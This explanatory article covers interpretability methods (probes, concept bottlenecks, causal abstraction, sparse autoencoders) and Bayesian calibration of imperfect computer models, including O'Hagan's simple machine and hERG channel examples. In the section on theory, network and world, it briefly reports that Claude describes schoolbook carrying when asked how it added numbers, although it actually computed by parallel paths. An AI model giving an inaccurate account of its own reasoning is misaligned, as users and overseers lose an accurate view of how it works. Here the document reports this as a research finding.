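# Explaining neural networks in the vocabulary of a human theory that may be wrong

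## How can a human vocabulary be the wrong one for explaining a network?

A neural network is a computer program that turns an input into an output using a very large set of numbers, which a training procedure sets from examples. No programmer writes the steps that the finished network follows. Language models such as Claude "learn their own strategies to solve problems" during training, according to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025). Interpretability researchers try to work out what those strategies are.

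Researchers usually start explaining a network with variables taken from a human account of the task. A linguist looks inside the network for parts of speech, a radiologist for clinical signs, and a student of arithmetic for the carried digit. The human account is the *reference theory*, and its set of variables is its *vocabulary*, or *ontology*. Many human theories have turned out to be wrong, and even a correct one may describe a way of doing the task that the network does not use. So a researcher who finds a poor match has to identify exactly which things failed to match.

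### Looking inside a network

To add 47 and 38, a pupil adds 7 and 8, writes down 5, carries 1, and adds that 1 to 4 and 3 to get 8, so the answer is 85. The school method is a reference theory of addition, and the carry is one of its variables. Suppose a network adds two-digit numbers reliably, and someone wants to know whether it carries.

A network computes in layers. Each layer turns the previous layer's list of numbers into a new one. These numbers are the network's *activations*. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, write this as a₀ = x and aₗ = fₗ(aₗ₋₁), where x is the input, fₗ is the computation in layer l, and the last list is the output. Anyone with access to the network can inspect every activation, but they are unlabelled. A single position in the list often responds to several things that a person would consider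 unrelated, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*.

A *probe* is a small model that a researcher trains to read one chosen variable from the activations. To probe for the carry, the researcher runs the network on a few thousand sums, records the activations of one layer, labels each sum by whether it needs a carry, and trains a simple classifier to predict the label from the activations. If the classifier does well on new sums, the layer contains information about the carry.

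In a *concept bottleneck model*, the designers build in the vocabulary. The network must first predict a set of human-chosen concepts and then work out its answer from those predictions. *Concept frustration* (Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues, 2026) studies a linear version, in which the concept predictions are ĉ = Qa, where a is the list of activations and Q is a matrix of learned weights. A second simple step turns ĉ into the answer. An adding network of this kind would have to output the carry before it gave the sum, and a teacher could correct a wrong carry and watch the sum change.

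A simpler algorithm is a *causal abstraction* of a network when changing one of the algorithm's variables has the same effect as making the matching change to the network's activations. Researchers can test this by swapping activations. For example, they can run the network on 41 + 32, which needs no carry, but replace the activations that supposedly stand for the carry with those from 47 + 38, which needs one. If the network carries the way students learn to in school, it should now answer 83 instead of 73.

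A researcher who doesn't want to start from a list of variables can train a *sparse autoencoder*. It approximates each list of activations h as a combination of patterns from a large dictionary, h ≈ Dz, where the columns of D are the patterns and z gives the amount of each. Training minimises ‖h − Dz‖² + λ‖z‖₁. The first term penalises bad reconstruction, and the second pushes most entries of z to zero, so only a few patterns are active at a time. Training uses no human labels, but someone still has to look at the inputs that activate a pattern and name it. The method also depends on theory because, as Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) point out in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, anyone who uses it assumes that the network's concepts are rarely active and combine by addition.

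### The theory, the network and the world

Explaining a network with a human theory involves three things: the theory, the network, and the part of the world that both are about. The theory can be true or false of the world, and the network can predict the world well or badly. Whether the theory correctly describes the network's own computation is a separate question, called *faithfulness*. *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (Oh and Jin, 2026) similarly distinguishes phenomenon, model and explanation. In that paper, the explanation is something a researcher extracts from the finished network, whereas a reference theory exists beforehand. Extending the paper's argument to reference theories is therefore an inference, but a small one, because in both cases someone has a description that fits the network and wants to know whether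 it also fits the world.

The carrying method taught in school always gives the right sum, but it is a poor description of how Claude adds. Anthropic's researchers found that Claude uses parallel paths, one of which estimates the rough size of the answer while another works out the last digit. Yet when a user asks how it got the sum, Claude describes carrying. Conversely, a false theory can describe a network accurately, for instance because the network learned from people who believed it.

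It is easy to confuse claims about a model with claims about the world. When a bank's model turns down a loan, "a higher income would have changed the decision" is a claim about the model, while "a higher income would have made this applicant repay" is a claim about the world. *Towards Compositional Interpretability for XAI* (2024) calls these M-type and W-type, and treats loan decisions as a case where the difference is subtle. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) argues that explanation methods by default explain the model, and that presenting their results as explanations of the world brings the field close to pseudo-science.

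Freiesleben and König (2023), in *Dear XAI Community, We Need to Talk!*, call it a misconception that networks arrive at human concepts by accident. They argue that people share concepts partly because they have to talk to one another, and that training does not require this of a network. A network with one narrow task can also do it using shortcuts. They were right that nothing guarantees a match, but their pessimism now looks overdone as a general forecast. By mid-2024 researchers were applying sparse autoencoders to models with billions of parameters, and many of the patterns they extract respond to recognisable meanings, words or grammatical functions. There is therefore some overlap with human concepts, though nobody knows how much. Barez and colleagues define a concept so that it needs no human description, and they regard concepts that are important to a network but have no human counterpart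 as underexplored. Some researchers want to coin new words for these concepts.

### Four faults of a vocabulary

A human vocabulary can lack a variable that the network uses. Parisini and colleagues imagine a traveller who believes that the Earth is flat and navigates by the distances to the North and South Poles. The traveller expects that getting nearer to one pole means getting farther from the other. Then the traveller dives into an ocean, and both distances shrink. Depth explains this, but the traveller has no such concept. A network that predicts positions from satellite signals might well use depth, and its handling of the two distances would then seem contradictory to the traveller. Measuring the distances more carefully would not help, because the traveller has already measured them correctly.

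A variable may split things that belong together or combine things that belong apart. *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (2025) compares two ways of explaining what individual neurons in image networks respond to, one using labels from human annotators and the other using labels from another model. Some of the disagreements arose from how finely each set of labels divides things up, as with "cushion" and "pillow". This affected 12% of the concepts. A standard database of word relations could merge 4% under a broader heading, and the other 8% appeared together in more than 75% of the images to which the explanation applied. A neuron that responds to any soft, stuffed object on a sofa would score badly against either word, even though nothing would be wrong with the neuron.

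A human theory can name the right variables but get the relations between them wrong. For example, a theory that falling barometers cause storms names two real things but is wrong about how they are related. Freiesleben and König describe a similar failure in bird classifiers. Some neurons are active when wings are visible, and the human account of how to recognise a bird implies that these neurons should matter, but removing one changes the classifier's answers slightly or not at all. The way Claude adds numbers is plausibly another case. Claude works out the last digit of the answer, as a pupil does with the school method. But the pupil does this first and then carries to the next column, while Claude estimates the size of the answer at the same time on a separate path.

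The variable may also be sound while the labels measure it badly. Suppose a hospital uses a form to ask patients whether they smoke. Smoking is real and clearly defined, but some smokers will tick "no", so a probe trained on the forms will learn to pick out the patients who admit to smoking. This is a question of what psychologists call construct validity, whether a measurement captures what its users think it captures. Ayonrinde and Jaburi raise the same question for interpretability. They argue that researchers can agree on all of a study's data and statistics and still disagree about what it measured, because they hold different theories.

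### What a poor fit leaves open

If the probe for the carry fails, the researcher may have chosen the wrong layer, or a probe too simple for the way the network stores the carry. So Barez and colleagues list "the property is not there" among the conclusions that nobody should draw from low probe accuracy. The network may also add by another route, as Claude does, or it may be a bad adder that has memorised common sums. With addition, the researcher need not doubt the theory itself, because everyone knows that the school method is correct arithmetic. In medicine or linguistics, where nobody can be so sure of the theory, the same low score could also mean that the theory is wrong about the world, in any of the four ways just described. Statisticians who calibrate computer models face the same problem, since a badly set parameter and a wrong model can produce the same error.

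Larger projects run into the same difficulty. *Embodied Explainability and Ontological Obstacles* (2026) examines a method Anthropic's researchers use to draw graphs of the steps inside a language model. The method gave readable graphs for only about 35% of prompts, and even for those the researchers had to group the network's features by hand into larger units that made sense to them. The method may be too weak for the remaining prompts, or the computation may have no description in terms a person would choose, and the percentage is compatible with both explanations.

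### What a good fit leaves open

Suppose instead that the probe finds the carry 99% of the time. Joshi and colleagues stress that a network need not use a variable just because a researcher can decode it. A powerful probe might compute the carry itself from the digits of the sum, which are also in the activations. Ayonrinde and Jaburi, borrowing criteria from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding, set three conditions for saying that activations represent a property. The activations must contain information about the property. Removing that information must make the network worse at its task. And it must be possible to insert the information where it does not belong, so that the network treats one input as another, as the swap from 47 + 38 attempts to do. Meeting all three conditions is good evidence that the network uses something like a carry. Several different accounts of its computation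 may still agree with every test so far, and Joshi and colleagues call such a set of accounts an equivalence class.

An explanation that fits a network may still not hold for the world. Oh and Jin illustrate this risk with a 2021 study by DeGrave, Janizek and Lee of networks that detected COVID-19 from chest X-rays. The networks did well on images they had not seen before. Heat maps of the regions that drove their answers highlighted the lungs but also the laterality markers, the small signs on an X-ray that tell left from right. Exchanging the markers between a positive and a negative image changed the output far more than exchanging random patches of the same size, which showed that the heat maps were correct. The markers have nothing to do with infection, but they revealed where an image came from, and the positive and negative images came from different sources. The networks lost about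 half their performance on images from new hospitals.

Testing at new hospitals exposed that mistake but might not expose the next one. Oh and Jin consider a patient's posture, which could correlate with the diagnosis in every population anyone can test. A network that detects the disease and one that detects the posture would then make the same predictions and pass the same checks. They also suppose two networks that are right about every possible input, only one of which works the way the phenomenon does. Only that network's faithful description would also be true of the world, but neither the predictions nor the faithfulness of the descriptions would show which network it was. This seems right as an argument that accuracy and faithfulness can't prove a description true of the world, but they may still count as evidence. Oh and Jin allow that a description of an accurate network can become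 a hypothesis worth testing, provided that independent theory or an experiment on the phenomenon itself supports it.

A good fit between a theory and a network is the weakest evidence for the theory when the network learned its vocabulary from that theory. Suppose that specialists label X-rays by a rule that mistakes a harmless shadow for a sign of disease, and that engineers train a concept bottleneck model on those labels. The model will learn to treat the shadow as the sign. A probe will find the sign in the activations, swaps will have the effects that the specialists expect, and accuracy will be high as long as the same specialists label the test images. This example is deduced from how such training works, not taken from a reported experiment. Oh and Jin make the general point that when designers impose a causal structure on a network, finding that structure there afterwards is not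 a discovery about the world. To catch the specialists' mistake, someone would need a fact that their rule did not produce, such as whether the patient later fell ill.

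## How does calibration separate a badly set parameter from a wrong model?

Scientists often write a theory as a computer model, a program that solves the theory's equations to make a prediction. An experimenter can control or measure some of the model's inputs, such as time or temperature. The others, called *parameters*, are numbers that nobody can measure directly. *Calibration* means setting the parameters so that the output matches observations. If the match stays poor, either the settings or the theory may be wrong, and a failed probe leaves the same ambiguity. Calibration compares a theory directly with the world, with no neural network in between, so the mathematics is simpler and statisticians have worked it out in detail.

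A model's output can differ from reality because of errors in its inputs, such as a badly set parameter, or errors in its structure. *UQ and Inverting Imperfect Models* (O'Hagan, 2016) lists wrong or incomplete science and programming bugs as structural errors. Calibration can correct a bad setting, but it can only hide bad science, by moving the parameters to values that make up for the mistake.

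### Kennedy and O'Hagan's equation

Modellers traditionally adjusted the parameters until the output fitted, and then made predictions with the fitted values. Kennedy and O'Hagan (2001), in *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Models*, wanted to improve on this in two ways. Their predictions would include the uncertainty that remains about the parameters after fitting, and would correct for a model that misses the data even at its best settings. They tried the method on measurements from a release of radiation at Tomsk in Russia and on a simulated nuclear accident. In its usual form, their equation is

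y = m(x, θ) + δ(x) + ε

Here y is an observation made at input x, and m(x, θ) is the output of the computer model at that input when its parameters have the values θ. Measurement noise, ε, changes from one observation to the next and averages out over many of them. The remaining term, δ(x), is the *model discrepancy*, the difference between reality and the model that remains at the parameters' true or best values. It is a function of x, so the model may be nearly right for some inputs and badly wrong for others. Repeating a measurement doesn't reduce it. (The 2001 version also multiplies m by an unknown constant, which many later accounts drop.)

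Now suppose that a modeller has set the parameters to some wrong value θ′. The misfit is then

y − m(x, θ′) = [m(x, θ) − m(x, θ′)] + δ(x) + ε

The term in square brackets is the *parameter error*, which a better setting would remove. The modeller sees only the total on the left. Repeated measurements can average away ε, but the modeller must still separate the remaining sum into parameter error and discrepancy.

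Kennedy and O'Hagan do this with Bayesian statistics. The analyst starts with a *prior*, a probability distribution expressing beliefs about the unknowns before seeing any data, and updates it with the data to get a *posterior*. In their equation both θ and the whole function δ are unknown, so both need a prior.

### Physical and tuning parameters

How much the division matters depends on what the parameters are. A *physical parameter* has a true value outside the model. *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Experiments and Extrapolation* (Li and Xiong, 2026) gives the example of climate researchers who used observations and simulations to infer how sensitive the climate is and how fast the deep ocean takes up heat. A *tuning parameter* exists only to make the model work, and nobody expects to find its value in nature. A modeller can therefore adjust a tuning parameter to make up for missing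 science if doing so improves the predictions, but adjusting a physical parameter for the same reason gives a false value for a real quantity.

A good fit does not reveal whether a parameter is badly set or the model is wrong. The physics textbook chapter *Introduction to discrepancy models* warns that scientists traditionally take a close fit as a sign that the parameters have captured the underlying process, although in an imperfect model they may be only "fitting variables". The standard definitions also obscure the difference. *A Review of Bayesian Surrogate Modeling for High-Dimensional Computer Simulations* (Collins, Huerta and colleagues, 2026) defines θ as the true or best-fitting value of the parameter. These values are the same if the model is correct, but they can be far apart if it is wrong.

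### The simple machine

O'Hagan (2014), in *Inverting an Imperfect Model*, demonstrates this with an invented machine that turns effort x into work y. The model is y = βx. The parameter β is physical: it is the rate at which the machine would convert effort into work if nothing were lost, and its true value is 0.65. The real machine loses some work to friction, and delivers

r(x) = 0.65x / (1 + 0.05x)

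At an effort of 1, the model with the true β predicts 0.65 and the machine delivers 0.62. At an effort of 4, the model predicts 2.60 and the machine delivers 2.17. Even so, β still has a clear meaning for the real machine. It is the slope of the machine's curve at the origin, where friction has not yet reduced the output.

O'Hagan left out δ and fitted a straight line through the origin to noisy measurements, using different numbers of observations over three ranges of effort. The table gives each estimate of β with its standard deviation in brackets, which measures how uncertain an engineer should be about β if the model is right.

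| Observations | x from 0.1 to 2 | x from 0.1 to 4 | x from 2 to 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.549 (0.063) | 0.562 (0.029) | 0.533 (0.023) |
| 31 | 0.656 (0.038) | 0.570 (0.017) | 0.529 (0.011) |
| 91 | 0.611 (0.021) | 0.571 (0.012) | 0.528 (0.007) |
| Unlimited | 0.605 (0) | 0.565 (0) | 0.529 (0) |

With unlimited data the engineer gets 0.605, 0.565 or 0.529, depending on where the measurements were taken, and never 0.65. This happens because the least-squares estimate for a line through the origin, Σxy / Σx², is the average of the ratios y/x, each weighted by x². For the real machine, that ratio is 0.65/(1 + 0.05x), which falls as effort rises. Under this weighting the typical x is about 1.5 in the lowest range, 3 in the middle one and 4.6 in the highest. Putting those values into 0.65/(1 + 0.05x) gives 0.605, 0.565 and 0.528, almost exactly O'Hagan's limits. So the engineer has measured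 the machine's average efficiency over a particular range of effort and mistaken it for a constant of the machine. This movement of the best-fitting value from one range to another is called *parameter drift*, and it can serve as a warning sign.

### Why more data makes the wrong answer more certain

With 11 observations between 0.1 and 4, the true value lies about three standard deviations from the estimate. With 91 it lies more than six standard deviations away, and in the highest range about seventeen. The error has hardly changed, but the standard deviation has shrunk. The one nearly correct estimate in the table, 0.656, was luck, since the estimate for the same range moves away from the true value with 91 observations.

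The reason is in how a Bayesian analysis without a discrepancy term scores each possible setting. Schenk and Romero (2026), in *A Framework for the Bayesian Calibration of Complex and Data-Scarce Models*, write the posterior as the prior multiplied by the likelihood, which depends on θ through

exp[ −Σ(yᵢ − m(xᵢ, θ))² / 2σ² ]

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise. Each new observation adds a squared misfit to the sum. In the middle range of the simple machine, the true value 0.65 fits worse than 0.565 by an average of (0.65 − 0.565)² times the mean of x², or about 0.04 per observation. That penalty adds up, so doubling the data roughly squares the odds against the truth. The calculation is correct if some straight line describes the machine. The engineer has assumed exactly that, and no number of measurements of y can make the formula consider anything else.

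The engineer could find the curve by plotting the data, but O'Hagan points out that this takes a lot of data even for the simple machine. In a climate model with many parameters, there may be no plot that shows the failure.

In O'Hagan's second example, "hot and cold", an object in a hot medium warms up and then cools as the medium cools. The model has two parameters and gives the object's temperature at time t as θ₁t·exp(−θ₂t), but the true temperature is 10t(1 + t²/10)^(−1.5). θ₁ is the initial rate of heating, with a true value of 10, and θ₂ controls cooling, with a true value of 0.413. With 91 observations, the estimate of θ₁ is 10.57 for times between 0.1 and 1, 11.11 for times between 0.2 and 2, and 12.77 for times between 0.4 and 4, each with a standard deviation below 0.2. Over the same ranges, the estimate of θ₂ improves from 0.159 to 0.401. Widening the range improved the estimate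 of θ₂ but worsened the estimate of θ₁, so someone who could check only θ₂ would have concluded that the calibration was working.

The example also shows that a parameter meant to be physical can lose some of its meaning when the model around it is wrong. Real cooling in this example isn't exponential, so nothing in reality corresponds exactly to θ₂. O'Hagan has to define its "true value" from the slope of the logarithm at the curve's point of inflection. That choice is reasonable, but a different one would have given a different true value.

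New kinds of measurement don't necessarily help either. *The ball-drop model*, another chapter of the same textbook, estimates the acceleration due to gravity, g, from a simulated ball dropped from a 60-metre tower. The model used for the estimate has no air resistance, but in the simulation drag cancels about nine-tenths of gravity by the end of the first second. The analysis used measurements of height at first, then added velocity, and finally acceleration. Without a discrepancy term, the estimate of g was wrong, and its uncertainty shrank with every addition.

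### Adding a discrepancy term

To put δ back, the engineer needs a prior for an unknown function. Kennedy and O'Hagan used a *Gaussian process*, which is a probability distribution over functions. If someone picks any finite set of inputs, the values of the function at those inputs jointly follow a normal distribution, the bell curve extended to several variables. Its mean is usually zero, so that before seeing data the analyst expects the model to be too high as often as too low. The rest is in the *kernel*, a formula for how strongly the function's values at two inputs vary together. A common choice is

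K(x, x′) = c² exp[ −(x − x′)² / 2ℓ² ]

where c sets the typical size of the discrepancy and ℓ sets how quickly it can change with x. If ℓ = 1, the values at two inputs 0.1 apart have a correlation of 0.995, and those at two inputs 4 apart have a correlation of 0.0003. The prior thus favours smooth curves but commits to no particular shape, as the chapter *The KOH and BOH frameworks* illustrates by drawing random functions from several such processes.

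O'Hagan added a term of this kind to the simple machine, using results from a study with Jenný Brynjarsdóttir. The posterior for β became much wider and so less overconfident, but it still missed 0.65. More data no longer narrowed it around a wrong value, but didn't make the estimate more precise either.

But the predictions improved a great deal inside the range of the data. With observations between 0 and 4, the prediction at x = 1.5 was good and got better with more observations. The Gaussian process fitted the curvature that the straight line lacked, so the sum of the two matched the machine. *Prediction based on the Kennedy-O'Hagan calibration model* (Tuo and Wu, 2017) proves that the predictions of a class of such methods are consistent, meaning that they converge on the real response as data accumulate. Tuo and Wu had earlier found cases in which the method gives unreasonable parameter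 values, so a calibrated model can predict almost perfectly while its parameters are wrong.

Outside the range of the data, the extra term does little to correct predictions. More data between 0 and 4 made no difference to the prediction at x = 6. O'Hagan found that prediction still acceptable, but predictions got worse as x increased. A Gaussian process predicts the discrepancy at a new input from the discrepancies at nearby inputs, weighted by the kernel. Far from the data, those weights are all close to zero, so the estimated correction returns to zero, leaving only the original straight line.

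Knowing the true β doesn't always improve predictions outside the range of the data. At an effort of 20 the simple machine delivers 6.5, but the straight line predicts 11.3 with the fitted value 0.565 and 13 with the true value 0.65, so the true value makes the prediction worse. In a simulated example from Li and Xiong, a method that recovered the parameter accurately did predict better outside the range of the data. However, the discrepancy at the true parameter in their example stays within fixed limits however far x moves, whereas in the simple machine it grows. To extrapolate well, the engineer would need to know both β and how friction behaves at efforts nobody has tried.

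### Why the data cannot divide the misfit

O'Hagan's explanation takes two lines. Let r(x) be reality. For the model and its discrepancy to match reality, they must satisfy

r(x) = m(x, θ) + δ(x)

and so, for any θ whatsoever, the choice

δ(x) = r(x) − m(x, θ)

gives a perfect fit. This is *non-identifiability*: different explanations fit all possible data equally well. Unlimited observations would reveal r(x) exactly, within their range, but they would say nothing about how to divide r(x) between the two terms.

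In the simple machine, reality is 1.18 at x = 2 and 2.17 at x = 4. If β is 0.65, the discrepancy δ at those points is −0.12 and −0.43. If β is 0.565, it is +0.05 and −0.09. Even an absurd value such as β = 2 works, with discrepancies of −2.82 and −5.83. All three pairs of β and δ make identical predictions at every x, so we could not tell them apart by measuring the machine's output.

The posterior nevertheless prefers some values of β, and that preference must come from the prior. *On the Improved Rates of Convergence for Matérn-type Kernel Ridge Regression* (2020) proves that, under certain conditions and with the kernel fixed in advance, Kennedy and O'Hagan's estimate converges to the θ that minimizes the leftover function r(x) − m(x, θ), by a measure of size and roughness that depends on the kernel. A different kernel can therefore lead to a different estimate, even with unlimited data.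 Tuo (2017), in *Adjustments to Computer Models via Projected Kernel Calibration*, concludes from this dependence on the prior that the method should count as inconsistent for estimating parameters.

This also explains why calibration misses the true β of 0.65. At that value, the leftover is −0.0325x²/(1 + 0.05x), which is negative everywhere and grows in size with x. A prior centred on zero makes that curve less plausible than a small one that crosses zero, like the one left by β = 0.565. The engineer's prior does not include the fact that friction always takes work away.

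One way to get a unique answer is to redefine the target. Tuo and Wu (2015), in *A theoretical framework for calibration in computer models*, proposed *L₂ calibration*, which defines it as the θ that minimises the squared difference between model and reality, integrated over the range of x. The data can identify this value. For the simple machine, it is the limit that least squares reaches with evenly spread observations, about 0.605 for the lowest range and 0.529 for the highest. These values are useful to someone who wants the best straight line, but they don't give the engineer the efficiency of a machine without friction.

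Li and Xiong measured how bad the problem can get in a simulation where the true parameter was 2.5 and the methods could choose any value from 1.5 to 3.5. Kennedy and O'Hagan's method had a mean squared error of 0.243 with 11 observations, 0.253 with 31 and 0.288 with 61. Picking a value at random from the permitted range would give an expected error of 0.333, so the method did little better than guessing, and more data did not improve it. L₂ calibration did worse than guessing, with an error above 0.62 at every sample size. Kennedy and O'Hagan's method did much better in a second simulation, where the parameter could range from 0.5 to 1.5 and the error was between 0.0004 and 0.012. An estimate of a non-identifiable parameter may therefore be close to the true value, but the modeller can't tell from the data whether it is.

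A different check confirms that the trouble comes from the unknown discrepancy and not from faulty software. *Computer code validation via mixture model estimation* (2026) simulated data, gave the program the true discrepancy and asked it to estimate the rest. The program recovered the calibration parameters stably. It still had difficulty with the numbers that describe the discrepancy's size and smoothness, because a finite set of observations can look much the same whether there is more noise and less discrepancy or less noise and more discrepancy. This check is only possible in a simulation, because the true discrepancy is otherwise unknown.

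### A wrong model that fits

Data can sometimes show that a model is wrong without revealing the values of its parameters. If enough measurements of the simple machine clearly follow a curve, no value of β will fit them, and the engineer can reject the straight-line model without knowing the true efficiency.

A more worrying case is a wrong model that fits perfectly. Suppose, as a variation on O'Hagan's example, that friction took the same share of the work at every level of effort, so that the machine delivered exactly 0.565x. The line y = 0.565x would fit perfectly over every range, so the estimate would not drift and there would be nothing for a discrepancy term to correct. But the model would still be wrong because it leaves out friction, and the engineer would still be wrong about the machine's efficiency without friction. The parameter absorbs all of the discrepancy because the discrepancy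 has the same shape as a change in the parameter. Exposing the error would take a different kind of evidence, such as a measurement of the heat in the bearings.

This limits what we can learn from a fitted discrepancy. Schenk and Romero's software lets users calibrate with or without a discrepancy term, and Schenk and Romero recommend including one when the user wants to check whether the model is adequate. A large fitted discrepancy is a good reason to suspect the model is wrong, but a small one is weaker evidence that it is right, because the parameters may have shifted to compensate for the model's errors.

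### The problem in 2026

Statisticians have not found a way to remove the ambiguity using the same data alone, and the derivation above suggests that none exists. *Posterior Geometry and Identifiability in Multi-Response Bayesian Calibration* (2026) describes the joint estimation of parameters and discrepancy as "fundamentally ill-posed" without additional structure. Collins and colleagues report that many still consider Kennedy and O'Hagan's method a gold standard for prediction within the range of the data, but that it has serious drawbacks when the main goal is to estimate the parameters. They describe θ and δ as "fundamentally confounded" and note that the prior can continue to influence the estimated parameters however much data is collected.

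The methods that do better all use outside information. People usually calibrate a model because they don't know enough about θ, so in O'Hagan's view the most useful information is about the discrepancy, δ. For the simple machine, an engineer who understands friction might know that δ is zero when there is no effort and becomes more negative as effort grows. Fitting y = βx could not have supplied that knowledge.

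## What tells a modeller that the model and not its settings is wrong?

To divide a misfit between parameter error and discrepancy, a modeller has to add an assumption, and the resulting estimate is only as good as that assumption. For the more modest aim of finding out whether the model is wrong at all, modellers look for warning signs in the fit, though most of these can also have other causes.

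### Assumptions that buy a separation

The most direct assumption is about the shape of the discrepancy, δ. In O'Hagan's simple machine, friction causes no loss at zero effort and very little at low effort. An engineer who knows this can require both δ and its slope to be zero at x = 0. Brynjarsdóttir and O'Hagan did so in 2014, using a prior that Xie and Xu (2018) describe in *Bayesian Projected Calibration of Computer Models* as a constrained Gaussian process prior. The condition on the slope mostly determines β. If β were 0.565, the gap between the machine and the line would have an initial slope of 0.65 − 0.565 = 0.085, which the prior rules out. The initial slope is zero only when β has its true value, 0.65.

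The drawback is that β now depends on the slope of the machine's curve at the origin, and measurements at high effort contain little information about that slope. The constraint also has to be true. If a tight seal took a fixed share of the work at every level of effort, δ would not start flat, and the engineer would get a wrong answer with a small error bar. *Variational Calibration of Computer Models* (Marmin and Filippone, 2018) notes that for an arbitrary black-box model, the knowledge needed to set such a constraint may be hard to get from anyone.

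Sometimes knowing the average of the discrepancy is enough. Li and Xiong (2022), in *Physical Parameter Calibration*, write the misfit at any setting θ as

δ(x, θ) = α(x) + b(x)(θ − θₚ)

where θₚ is the true physical value, α(x) is the discrepancy that remains there, and b(x) is the error that a wrong setting adds. They prove that the data identify a single parameter if the modeller fixes the average of α in advance and b does not average to zero. Estimating the average of α from the same data won't work, because a change in it can cancel a change in θₚ. For the simple machine at efforts from 0 to 4, the average output is 1.149 and the average effort is 2, so β = (1.149 + L)/2, where L is the average loss to friction. Assuming no loss gives 0.575, the true loss of 0.151 gives 0.65, and a guess of 0.2 gives 0.675. Li and Xiong suggest zero as the default, but for a falling ball they choose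 a non-zero constant because air resistance always acts in one direction.

Tuo and Wu's L₂ calibration does not need such knowledge because it changes the target to the θ that minimises the squared discrepancy. With noisy data, the method first fits a smooth curve to the observations without using the model, then finds the θ that brings the model's output closest to that curve. Tuo and Wu (2015) prove in *Efficient Calibration for Imperfect Computer Models* that ordinary least squares converges on the same target but uses the data less efficiently. The target is the best θ for predicting the response at an input picked at random from the range, but it may still be the wrong value for a physical parameter.

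Plumlee (2017) put a similar idea into the prior. At the θ that minimises ∫(r(x) − m(x, θ))² dx, the derivative with respect to θ is zero, as long as that θ is not at the edge of its permitted range. This gives

∫ (∂m/∂θ) δ(x) dx = 0

which means that δ is *orthogonal* to the model's sensitivity to θ. Plumlee's prior allows only discrepancies that meet this condition. *Computer code validation via mixture model estimation* writes it out for a linear model and explains that it stops δ from imitating a change in the parameters. In most models the sensitivity itself changes with θ, so the prior on δ has to change with it. Kennedy and O'Hagan's prior does not, a fault that Plumlee pointed out, according to *Calibration of inexact computer models with heteroscedastic errors* (2019).

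For the simple machine, the condition becomes ∫ x δ(x) dx = 0. But friction makes the true δ negative at every effort above zero, so the integral is negative and the orthogonal prior excludes the true δ. The method returns the least-squares value, about 0.565 for efforts up to 4. Orthogonality gives the modeller a unique and reproducible estimate, but that estimate equals the efficiency without friction only if the real discrepancy is also orthogonal.

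Another approach is to observe several outputs that depend on the same parameters. Marmin and Filippone credit Arendt and colleagues (2012) with showing that modelling such outputs jointly improves identifiability. A wrong θ can then fit the data only if a separate discrepancy compensates for it in every output, which the modeller assumes is unlikely. This is still an assumption, since for any θ there is a set of discrepancies that fits all the outputs perfectly. It is a poor assumption when the same missing science affects everything measured, as air resistance affects both the height and the velocity of a falling ball.

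Finally, a modeller can choose plausible values for θ before learning δ. *Learning model discrepancy* (Gardner, Rogers and colleagues, 2021) proposes this because θ and δ are not identifiable when estimated together. The modeller takes a set of values for θ from direct measurement or from the history matching described below, runs the model at each, fits a separate discrepancy to each run, and takes a weighted average of the corrected predictions. This stops δ from distorting the estimate of θ, but any error in θ still passes into δ.

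### Estimates that change with the experiment

These remedies don't test the model, but a modeller can do so by fitting it separately to different experiments and comparing the estimates. If the model is right, the estimates should agree within their uncertainty. The simple machine failed this test because its best-fitting β fell as the effort rose.

In *Empirical quantification of predictive uncertainty due to model discrepancy*, Shuttleworth, Lei and colleagues (2023) fit a single exponential to a process that decays as exp(−t) + exp(−t/10). The fitted time constant is 1.8 if the exponential matches the process's height and slope at t = 0, and 2.5 if it matches them at t = 0.75. The real time constants are 1 and 10. Over a short stretch of time either curve fits well, so someone with only one experiment would have little reason to doubt the single exponential.

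The main example is the hERG potassium channel, a pore that helps heart cells recover after each beat. Some drugs block it and cause dangerous heart rhythms, so safety assessors use models of it. In the laboratory, a scientist applies a planned sequence of voltages, called a protocol, and records the current. The models describe channels that switch between states such as open, closed and inactive, at rates that depend on the voltage.

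Shuttleworth and colleagues generated artificial data from a published five-state model and fitted a published four-state model to it. They used five protocols, with ten noisy datasets for each. For the parameter that sets how steeply the opening rate rises with voltage, the five protocols gave estimates of 0.073, 0.079, 0.037, 0.084 and 0.054 per millivolt, each with a standard deviation below 0.0001. When they fitted the correct five-state model to the same data, its estimates agreed across protocols, so the protocols alone did not cause the differences. Not every parameter of the wrong model varied so clearly between protocols. The maximal conductance, which sets the current when all the channels are open, stayed between 0.15 and 0.16 microsiemens, close to its true value of 0.152.

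In a second experiment they fitted the four-state model to data generated from that same model, so the structure was right, but they held the maximal conductance at a wrong value. In both experiments they then used the five fitted versions to predict the current under a sixth protocol that resembles heartbeats. The table gives the average gap between the highest and lowest predictions, and how often the true current fell between them.

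| Model fitted | Average gap (nanoamperes) | True current inside the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Four states, correct structure and conductance | 0.0002 | 94% |
| Four states, correct structure, a quarter of the true conductance | 0.074 | 34% |
| Four states, correct structure, four times the true conductance | 0.043 | 53% |
| Four states, data from the five-state model | 0.075 | 34% |
| Five states, data from the five-state model | 0.0007 | 87% |

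A model with the wrong states and a correct model with one badly set constant gave almost the same result. Drift can therefore show that something the modeller held fixed is wrong, but not whether the error is in an equation or a number. Shuttleworth and colleagues point out that the difference is partly a matter of description. Each of their models is a larger model with some of the switching rates set to zero, so a missing route between states is also a rate wrongly fixed at zero. Whether a modeller calls an error structural depends on which quantities the fit could change.

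The gap is also a poor error bar, since with the wrong structure the true current lay outside it about two-thirds of the time. Estimates can also disagree simply because an experiment may constrain a parameter only weakly. Under the heartbeat protocol, very different settings produced nearly the same current, so the researchers used it only for testing. In real experiments, unlike simulated ones, the cell may also differ from one recording to the next. The protocols are short partly so that a laboratory can run them all on one cell.

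### Misfits with a pattern

If a model is right and the noise in each measurement is independent, the *residuals* (the differences between the data and the fitted model) should be scattered around zero. A long run of residuals with the same sign suggests that the model is missing something systematic. For the simple machine with β at 0.565, the residuals are mostly positive below an effort of 3 and mostly negative above it.

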